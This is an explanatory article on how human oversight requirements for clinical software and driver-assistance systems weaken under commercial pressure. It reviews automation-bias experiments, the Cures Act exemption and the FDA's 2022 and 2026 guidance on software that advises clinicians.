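# How human-in-the-loop requirements weaken under commercial pressure in medicine and transport

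## What human oversight requirements ask for and how they can weaken

A human oversight requirement is a law, approval condition or product label that allows people to use software only if someone plays a stated part in its work. Such requirements apply to programs that recommend treatments, read medical scans, help decide insurance claims, steer cars and fly aircraft. The person's part varies widely. A hospital doctor who receives a drug recommendation from a program has to approve it before the pharmacy dispenses the drug. A driver whose car steers and brakes by itself has to watch the road and take over if the car makes a mistake, but the car keeps going even if the driver does nothing.

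The doctor is a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve or act on each output before it takes effect. The driver is a human on the loop, meaning the system acts by itself while a person monitors it, or audits a sample of its work, and can intervene. In practice, people use these terms more loosely. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article on how law places people in automated decisions, counts anyone involved in a particular decision as "in" the loop, including people who have no real chance of doing the job well. The American Medical Informatics Association, a professional body, calls the idea "widely endorsed but poorly defined" in its *Proposed Policy Positions*. The lack of a clear definition leaves firms and agencies room to reinterpret the phrase later.

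In medicine, the line between having a human in the loop and having one on the loop is now a practical question. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for clinical software. At the lower levels, the software may prepare an order but a clinician must authorise it before it goes out, while at the higher levels the software executes orders without anyone authorising each one. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research more*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) doubt that monitoring makes up for the lost approval. They liken the human on the loop to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student appears at the office. The doctor depends on the software to recognise hard cases and refer them, and they judge AI to be much worse at that than at medical exams.

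### Four kinds of requirement

The most familiar kind of oversight requires a human to approve each decision. Some of these requirements are older than the software they now apply to. For example, only certain professionals may write prescriptions, so a program that recommends a prescription drug needs a human to prescribe it.

Constant supervision applies where the machine acts too quickly or too often for anyone to approve each step. The main example is Level 2 driver assistance, which steers, accelerates and brakes but requires the driver to supervise at all times. This duty to supervise is based on the international road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968, which require every moving vehicle to have a driver able to control it.

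Minimum staffing rules fix how many qualified people must be present, such as two pilots in an airliner's cockpit, regardless of what the automation is doing. An inspector can enforce such a rule by counting people, but a headcount doesn't show whether they are paying attention.

The last kind exempts a system from regulation if a human can check its output. The 21st Century Cures Act, a US statute of 2016, excludes from medical device regulation some software that advises health professionals if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Crootof and colleagues point out that this condition concerns the designer's intent. The statute does not require anyone to do the review or to give the professional time for it. The human check can therefore disappear in practice without anyone breaking a rule, which is hardly possible with a minimum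 crew requirement.

### How devices and cars reach the market

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Whether software counts as a device depends largely on its intended use, meaning the purpose and conditions of use that the manufacturer states. The same code may therefore be an unregulated office tool or a regulated diagnostic device.

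The FDA sorts devices by risk. Most in the lowest class need no review before sale. A moderate-risk device usually needs clearance, which requires the maker to show that it is substantially equivalent to a product already legally on the market. A high-risk device needs approval, which requires evidence of its own safety and effectiveness. New kinds of low- or moderate-risk device that have no predecessor to compare with can use a separate route called De Novo. Human oversight is often part of a device's intended use. If the FDA clears a program to flag suspicious scans for a radiologist who still reads every scan, the company generally has to return to the FDA with new evidence before selling it as a replacement for the radiologist.

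FDA guidance explains how the agency interprets the law and what it plans to enforce, but unlike statutes and regulations, it does not bind companies. Companies still plan around it because it helps them predict enforcement. The FDA can revise guidance far faster than Congress can amend a statute. It can also announce enforcement discretion, which means choosing not to enforce a rule that still legally applies.

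American carmakers, by contrast, certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not approve a model before it goes on sale. The agency relies mainly on recalls after that.

A recall is a formal correction or removal of a defective product. A vehicle recall can be a software update sent over the air, and a medical device recall can consist of new instructions to hospitals while the device stays in use. The content of a recall is therefore more informative about human oversight than the fact that one occurred. An update that makes a car check whether the driver is looking at the road changes what happens on the road, while a sterner warning in the manual may not.

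### Why watching a machine is hard

Human oversight requirements assume that people can do the job. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks, gives the classic reasons to doubt this. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the system and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people poorly prepared both to take over and to monitor. Manual skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may be an inexperienced one when an emergency comes, and emergencies require more skill than usual. The operator also doesn't have a feel for the current state of the process. People who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get this, but an operator who must suddenly take over has no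 such time. Monitoring is also difficult because, as vigilance studies had found, even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Someone who approves each decision avoids some of this, but another of Bainbridge's points also applies to them. If a company installs a computer because it decides better than a person, the person has no obvious standard for overruling it. Bainbridge called that "an impossible task". Later experiments measured the difficulty by studying automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

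Bainbridge suggested two remedies, both of which cost money. Operators could take hands-on control for a short period in each shift or, if managers won't accept that, practise on a simulator. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training, even when the buyer automated to save on labour.

In *The Ironies of Automation Law*, Jones (2015) applied the argument to policy and urged lawmakers to treat person and machine as interdependent. Some rules already do this. According to Crootof and colleagues, US railway rules require designers of automatic train control to keep the operator involved for at least thirty minutes at a time, to give adequate warning before the operator has to act, and to show what the automation is doing and why. Rules can therefore specify the conditions under which a human check works, but many only require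 that a human be involved.

### What the check costs and who bears the harm

A human check adds wage costs and slows the service. It also limits how many cases the service can handle, because a reviewer cannot take on a thousand more overnight the way software can.

A company can have a reason to drop a worthwhile review if it bears only part of the harm the review prevents. Suppose a review costs $5, the software makes a harmful mistake in one case out of 200, the reviewer catches half of these mistakes, and each uncaught mistake does $10,000 of damage. On average, the review prevents $25 of harm (10,000 × 1/200 × 1/2), five times its cost. But if the company paying the reviewer bears only a tenth of the damage, the review saves the company $2.50 and costs it $5.

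By the same calculation, the review isn't worth its cost if the software errs harmfully in only one case out of 4,000. Each $5 review then prevents an average of $1.25 of harm, and the money would do more good elsewhere. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans, Porter and colleagues, 2025) argues along these lines for letting AI act alone on a defined subset of patients while it supports clinicians on the rest. Some defenders of human review also have a personal interest in keeping it. Doctors value their jobs, as Crootof and colleagues observe, and a profession can easily defend a post by saying that it catches errors.

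How much of the harm the company has to pay for depends on contracts and liability law. Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* argues that contractual limits on liability and problems in negligence and product liability law distance AI makers from responsibility for the harm and make injured people less likely to recover any compensation.

The reviewer's own incentives also favor accepting the AI's output. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a benign cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the output could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care, but overriding it requires the doctor to complete extra documentation and justify skipping the biopsy, and exposes them to liability for a delayed diagnosis if the algorithm proves right. An employer who wants doctors to override the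 software when they should has to pay for the extra time this takes.

Companies nevertheless have reasons to keep a human involved. One is the exemption described above, and another is that the human can take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) borrows its title from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who protects the technology by absorbing the blame for a system they barely control.

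Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that should have stayed on, and headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and it later emerged that workers had been told to test valves in a way that cut corners and saved the managers money and time. The other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Elish writes that under certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. This leaves the pilot as the only part of the system to blame if the handover goes wrong.

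Elish writes about public perceptions of blame more than legal liability, and does not claim that the pattern is universal. For example, the manufacturer was blamed after the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Crootof and colleagues extend the idea to law. As long as the person at the controls is held liable, designers have an incentive to put someone there, even if that person cannot effectively change the outcome.

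Together, these incentives favour using a person who costs little and still carries the responsibility. The result is usually nominal review, in which that person signs off without the time, information or authority to change anything.

### Four routes by which a requirement weakens

A requirement can lose force in four ways, and only one of them involves an open decision that the human is unnecessary.

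- Narrowing keeps the requirement but applies it to fewer products, tasks or cases. A hospital that once had a doctor read every scan might, for instance, come to have one read only the scans that the software flags.
- Reinterpretation leaves the words alone while the regulator or the firm reads them as asking for less. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that advises clinicians, with no change to the statute, and Goodman and Morgan expect that many tools which would probably have needed its sign-off can now do without.
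- Circumvention leaves the requirement standing on paper while practice makes the human unable or unlikely to perform it. A reviewer with a queue that allows seconds per case is an example, whether or not anyone planned it that way.
- Authorised removal happens when a regulator openly drops the human check after reviewing evidence that the system is safe without it. The FDA did this for IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a specialist to interpret them; its maker carries malpractice insurance, since it can no longer point to a doctor.

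The categories overlap at the edges. A softer reading of a statute, for one, usually leaves fewer products under it.

Commercial pressure takes different forms along these routes. Staffing cuts and production targets tend to lead to circumvention. Marketing can too, if it encourages customers to trust a system more than its manual allows, and critics have long accused Tesla of marketing Autopilot this way. Companies lobby to change the text of a rule or how the agency interprets it. The wish to avoid approval or training costs has its effect earlier and is harder to see, because it shapes what a company builds and what it says the product is for.

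### Evidence that pressure caused a change

A company's gain from a weaker rule does not prove that the company caused the change. Scholars of regulatory capture, the process by which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates, have struggled with this problem for decades. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss define capture as regulation directed repeatedly away from the public interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself". New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes this definition and notes that most claims of capture lack a rigorous causal argument. Carpenter and Moss (2014) write in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that past research has offered a good deal of association and correlation, and in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* they call the weakness of the evidence an open secret of the field.

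The best evidence that commercial pressure weakened an oversight requirement comes from documents that tie the change to money, such as a contract with a quota that leaves no time for review, or an internal message that gives cost as the reason for dropping a training course. Lobbying records are nearly as good if they show a company asking for wording that the agency then adopted. The agency may have had its own reasons, though, so it is worth checking its published reasoning before drawing that conclusion. Timing, savings and industry praise only suggest pressure, because they would look much the same if the regulator had become convinced that the software was safe.

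A company can lobby hard for a reform that patients also need, so a change it lobbied for isn't necessarily bad. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests that one way to judge whether a policy serves the public interest is to compare it with the intent of the statute behind it, and to treat capture as a matter of degree.

Duke University built Sepsis Watch, an alert system, to catch sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In a passage that Crootof and colleagues quote, its developers wrote that they worked closely with regulatory officials to ensure that it qualified as clinical decision support (software that gives health professionals recommendations about a patient's care) and was not a diagnostic device. The passage shows a deliberate effort to stay in the more lightly regulated category, but not that money was the reason, which remains an inference for a system built inside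 a university hospital.

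## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch a machine's errors

Weakening an oversight requirement does little harm if the reviewer was already catching few errors. Researchers have tested whether reviewers catch errors mostly by giving professionals wrong advice from a real or fake AI system and counting how often they follow it. In most of these experiments, the wrong advice made professionals less accurate, but the size of the drop varied widely.

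### Why rare errors are the hardest to catch

Besides being prone to automation bias, reviewers lose attention over time, as Bainbridge noted of plant operators. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and Mackworth demonstrated it in the laboratory in 1948. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes two ways it can happen: observers may become less able to tell a target from everything else, or more reluctant to report one.

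People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage screening task run by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people found about 93% of the targets when half the images contained one, but only about 70% when 1% did, according to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* suggests that part of the explanation is that people can get into the habit of answering "nothing there" too quickly.

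Radiologists are also more likely to miss cancers when cancer is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a hospital's screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers in the ordinary work than in this session.

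Similarly, someone who checks software that is wrong in one case out of 50 sees mostly correct outputs. As the software improves, its errors become rarer and so probably easier to miss. Most of the experiments below use a much higher error rate, because researchers need enough errors to count. In this respect the participants had an easier job than real reviewers, though real reviewers are also responsible for patients.

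### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The radiologists rated each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

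| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment had no round without suggestions, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of this literature, adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use and that no patient depended on the answers.

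In a 2026 study, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten breast-screening readers interpret a set of mammograms unaided and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, of the cancers the AI failed to mark, readers found a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. On healthy images that the AI had marked as suspicious, however, they were correct more often with the AI (39%) than without it (21%). A reviewer may therefore be a reasonable safeguard against software's false alarms but a poor one against the cases it misses.

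False alarms can still mislead beginners. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Of the scans on which the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable when they worked without the AI and 23.3% when they used it. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable both times. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that false alarms don't mislead experts, especially given the mammography results.

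Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explaining an AI's predictions helps clinicians catch its errors. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half saw explanations alongside the AI's predictions. With a sound model and explanations, accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline. With a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations didn't significantly reduce that loss.

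Some of those explanations clearly showed that the model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. This is a problem for the Cures Act exemption, which depends on a professional being able to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA has cited automation bias when interpreting that condition.

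### Advice from language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, often with reasons and references, so a doctor may have to redo much of the reasoning to check it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

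The physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Both averages include three cases on which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it does not show that training is useless.

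Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied the effect of references. They built a system that answers dermatology questions and cites its sources, and tested it on 46 physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered a question alone, saw the system's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could then revise their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

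Citations seemed to both help and harm by making physicians more likely to accept the system's answer. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the system, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did. The samples are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so some physicians may have judged a source supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Even so, the result suggests that citations offer poor protection against errors if readers do not check them carefully.

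Some trials find no serious problem. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised crossover trial of image-reading software, harm from pathologists adopting a wrong AI output occurred in only 12 of 5,264 assisted observations, or 0.2%. The rate was low largely because the software erred in only 120 observations. About one in ten of those errors did this kind of harm, which is still far better than the mammography results. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no detectable sign that doctors had copied the chatbot's content into their notes. The trial did not plant errors, however, so it did not test whether doctors would have caught a mistake.

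### When the software is better than its reviewer

The experiments so far show that people perform worse when software gives them bad advice. Judging whether a human check is worth having requires a different comparison, between the person and the software together and the software alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. The combination scored 0.64 higher than the human alone, a medium to large effect, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision.

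The result depended strongly on whether the human or the AI was better alone. When the human was better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the machine, though they did not test this directly.

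In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors working with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). Models newer than GPT-4 are more likely to outperform the doctors who check them.

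These comparisons are a limited guide to policy. Experiments usually count every error equally, but a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still be worth keeping if they catch the fatal errors. The pooled studies include students and online workers as well as doctors. Some of the best evidence for AI in medicine also comes from studies that did not test the AI alone, such as a large Swedish trial in which AI-supported reading found more breast cancers than standard double reading.

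### What a reviewer removes from 1,000 cases

Suppose a program gets 2% of 1,000 cases wrong, and a doctor who reviews every case catches 40% of the errors. The program makes 20 errors, the doctor catches 8, and 12 reach patients. The review cuts the error rate from 2% to 1.2%, which is useful but far from the guarantee that "a doctor checks every case" seems to offer.

Suppose the employer halves the time for each review. If the share of errors caught falls in proportion, the reviewer catches 20% of the errors, or 4, and 16 reach patients, a third more than before. If instead each minute of review gives the same chance of catching an error that the reviewer has not yet spotted, the shorter review catches about 23%, and between 15 and 16 errors get through. Either way, the employer saves half the cost of review, and the records still show that a person approved all 1,000 cases.

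No experiment has established exactly how the number of errors caught depends on review time, and the relation surely differs between tasks. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that participants relied significantly more on the AI when they were short of time, including when it was wrong. But the AI's advice also seemed to reduce the overall loss of accuracy caused by hurrying. Time pressure may therefore increase both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice.

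The example leaves out correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The program got 980 cases right, and if the reviewer overturns 1% of those, they add about 10 errors, more than the 8 they caught. The check reduces total errors only if the reviewer overturns fewer than about 0.8% of the correct outputs. If a better program is wrong in only 0.5% of cases and the reviewer still catches 40% of its errors, the limit falls to about 0.2%. A check that used to reduce errors can therefore start to add them as the program improves, even if the reviewer performs as well as before.

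### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

Bainbridge warned that plant operators would lose manual skills they did not use. The first direct evidence on whether doctors lose skills in this way when they use AI came from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such software in late 2021.

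*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports on 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the AI software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations afterwards. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

Zhou urges caution because the study was observational and the patients in the two periods differed in sex and in how many had sedation. The researchers adjusted for such differences but could have missed others. They also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

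A later trial in Norway found no significant loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment, neither group's rate differed significantly between the first phase and the last.

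The Norwegian trial is stronger because it was prospective and larger, and it followed the same doctors throughout. Experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed were an estimated 0.93 times their earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That range includes a modest loss but not the Polish estimate of 0.69, though the comparison is rough because the two studies counted different growths. Together, the studies make a large loss of skill within months look doubtful, but they don't show what happens over years or to doctors who train with the software from the start.

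### Whether the law should rely on reviewers

Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms in government, thinks this kind of evidence undermines much existing policy. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 40 policies that prescribe human oversight and argued that people are unable to perform the oversight required. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed tools. An agency can adopt an unreliable algorithm that it could not otherwise defend, on the ground that an official makes the final decision. If the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

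On this view, a weak check can be worse than none. Whether it is depends on what the agency would do without the check. If the agency would have to prove that the tool works or stop using it, the weak check does harm by letting it do neither. If it would use the tool anyway, catching 8 of 20 errors is better than catching none.

At least one case in medicine supports Green's worry. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez recounts that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had been free to ignore any alert, but they saw alerts one patient at a time, and even a careful doctor can't work out a program's error rate that way.

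Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025) that doctors, as the "human in the loop", do a large share of the work of keeping medical AI safe and are poorly prepared for it. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises the reasons: most clinicians lack the expertise to evaluate AI, and rushed workplaces leave them little time to try. The problem is worst in poorly funded hospitals, which also have the least capacity to test software before using it.

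In the short term, Price wants hospitals to give clinicians narrow, clearly defined oversight tasks, along with training and support. In the longer term, regulators would test AI on the assumption that it will get little expert supervision, and experts would audit random samples of its work after it goes on sale. One attraction is that such software could serve places with few specialists, where a rule requiring specialist review may leave patients with neither the software nor a specialist.

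eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a 2026 survey in which 99% of physicians said they should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. They have an obvious interest in that answer, but there are good arguments for it even if doctors catch few errors. A doctor may know something that is not in the medical record, for instance that a patient will not take a drug that once made them ill. A patient who objects to a decision needs someone who can hear the objection and change the result. And a named person who must give reasons for following or rejecting the software leaves a record that others can examine later.

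Those benefits also require time and authority. A reviewer who has seconds per case cannot learn what the record omits, and a doctor who answers for decisions they could not really influence is another example of Elish's moral crumple zone. This reply is therefore a good argument for substantive review but a weak one for nominal review.

The other reply is that experiments have tested badly designed checks. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers used by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that most gave participants no chance to learn from their mistakes. Studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out showed somewhat better results. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when participants also got this feedback and with losses when they did not. The pattern is tentative because few experiments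 have varied feedback directly. Such feedback is also hard to provide in a clinic, where a missed cancer may go undetected for years.

An employer could give reviewers faster feedback by planting cases with known answers in their queue, as airports do with images of weapons. The results so far are modest. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that detection was no better with planted cases than with a second person reading every image. A second reader roughly doubles the labour cost of the check.

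## The FDA and software that advises doctors, 2016 to 2026

The experiments on wrong advice matter for US law because the Cures Act of December 2016 leaves some software that advises health professionals unregulated, provided those professionals can check its advice. Companies can sell this software without FDA clearance or approval and without giving the agency any evidence that the advice is accurate. The FDA explained which software is exempt in draft guidance in 2017 and 2019 and in final guidance in 2022 and 2026.

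### The four criteria of the Cures Act

Software qualifies for the exemption only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. Image and signal criterion: the software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Information criterion: it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
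3. Recommendation criterion: it supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Review criterion: its maker intends the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, and does not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The FDA counts a single blood glucose result as medical information, but the repeated readings of a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Programs that read mammograms or brain scans do not qualify for the exemption, and neither does software that advises patients rather than health professionals. The exemption therefore covers software that advises professionals based on patient records, test results and medical literature. A language model gives this kind of advice when a doctor describes a case to it.

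The Cures Act's review criterion lets a doctor's opportunity to check the software's advice replace FDA examination. Elsewhere in device law, human oversight usually limits how people may use a product that the FDA has examined. By keeping a doctor formally in charge, a company saves the cost of a submission and its supporting studies, even if it expects the doctor to agree almost every time. The hospital has to supply the doctors' time for checking, and if it gives them little, the check is weaker.

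The maker usually judges for itself whether its product qualifies. The FDA recommends that companies tell users what the software is for, what information it needs and how its developers built and tested it. The software should also point out gaps in a patient's data, such as a missing test result. Companies may satisfy the criterion in other ways.

Some of this information is meant to help doctors judge whether the development data resemble their own patients and how well the validation studies went. Making these judgments is a small version of an FDA reviewer's job, and Price's doubts about whether clinicians have the training and time apply here too.

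Congress limited the exemption in two ways. Software that meets the legal test for the highest-risk class of device stays regulated. And if the health secretary finds that a type of exempt software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, the secretary can bring it back under regulation after notice and public comment.

### From the 2017 draft to the 2022 guidance

The FDA published its first interpretation, *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software* (2017), as a draft with a 60-day public comment period. The agency expected a professional to be able to reach the same recommendation without relying primarily on the software, which is hard when a program weighs hundreds of variables.

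The second draft, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019), had a 90-day comment period and sorted software into three groups: software outside the definition of a device, devices that the FDA meant to regulate, and devices that it did not intend to regulate because of its understanding of their risks. According to the National Law Review, the final guidance of September 2022 removed the third group and dropped software for patients and caregivers from its scope.

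The 2022 guidance was stricter in other ways too. The FDA now read the recommendation criterion as covering only software that gave doctors a list of options or complete information to consider. A program that gave a single answer, such as a risk score for a specific disease, was therefore a device. The FDA also excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, citing automation bias as one reason. The law firm McDermott, in its summary *FDA Issues Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance*, told companies to expect FDA oversight of many products previously classified as exempt.

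### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced this text on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January. The statute had not changed.

| Issue | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Fails the recommendation criterion, so the software is a device | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
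| Risk score | Counts as a specific output, so the software is a device | The FDA deleted this statement and gives several risk scores as examples of software it will leave alone |
| Time-critical decision | Fails the recommendation criterion | Fails the review criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review |
| Automation bias | Discussed under the recommendation criterion | Discussed under the review criterion |
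| Disclosure | Detailed account of the algorithm, data and validation | Largely the same list, at a level of detail suited to the user |

FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained in their March presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that software giving a single recommendation still fails the recommendation criterion. It remains a device in law, but the agency is exercising enforcement discretion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, another law firm's summary, overstates the change by telling clients that such software can now count as exempt.

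Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) observe in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the result for developers is the same for now. But the FDA can withdraw its discretion if it decides it needs to. In the 2019 draft, the FDA also proposed to use its discretion to leave devices alone, but because of their level of risk. Now it considers whether medicine offers one right answer, and the examples include a program that estimates a patient's chance of dying within a year of a lung transplant.

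The FDA has not explained how a company should decide that only one option is clinically appropriate. In one of its examples, a program that suggests diagnoses may show several possibilities, or only one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". If the program itself estimates those probabilities, its confidence determines whether the doctor sees any alternatives. The doctor would then see none when the program is confident in a wrong diagnosis, which is when the doctor most needs them.

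The old rule may not have offered much more protection. The FDA accepts a list that the software has ranked by priority, so a company could have satisfied the rule by placing its preferred answer above two weaker ones. A doctor in a hurry might treat the top item like a single recommendation.

In all these examples, the FDA still expects a professional to consider the software's output, and in several it expects them to review, revise and finalise it. But the agency itself now checks less of this software, so more depends on the doctor.

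### The heart-risk calculator

The FDA's most useful example is a program that predicts a patient's risk of cardiovascular events, such as a heart attack. It uses weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a protein that rises when the heart is under strain. The program fails the recommendation criterion because it gives one specific output, but the FDA will not take action against it.

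Either of two small changes would bring it back under regulation. If the program also used genetic variants with no established relevance to the prediction, it would fail the image and signal criterion and the information criterion. If it used the original inputs but predicted the risk of an event in the next 24 hours, it would fail the review criterion, according to Faruq and Deoras. A doctor who learns that a patient may have a heart attack today has to act before there is time to examine how the program reached its conclusion.

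The FDA has not set a cut-off between "future" and "the next 24 hours". The software in its lung transplant example forecasts 90 days ahead and is not regulated, but a company with a seven-day or thirty-day forecast has to guess whether its product is. In other FDA examples, a program that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain is not regulated, while one for acute back pain after an injury is. The FDA also treats software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device, so a product like Duke's Sepsis Watch would probably be regulated today.

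The FDA sensibly considers urgency, because a doctor with no time cannot review anything, but it asks how long the medical decision can wait rather than how long the employer gives the doctor. A decision about ten-year heart risk can wait for weeks, yet a doctor may have to make it in the last two minutes of an appointment. The trial of ChatGPT's advice in Pakistan also suggests that ample time does not remove automation bias.

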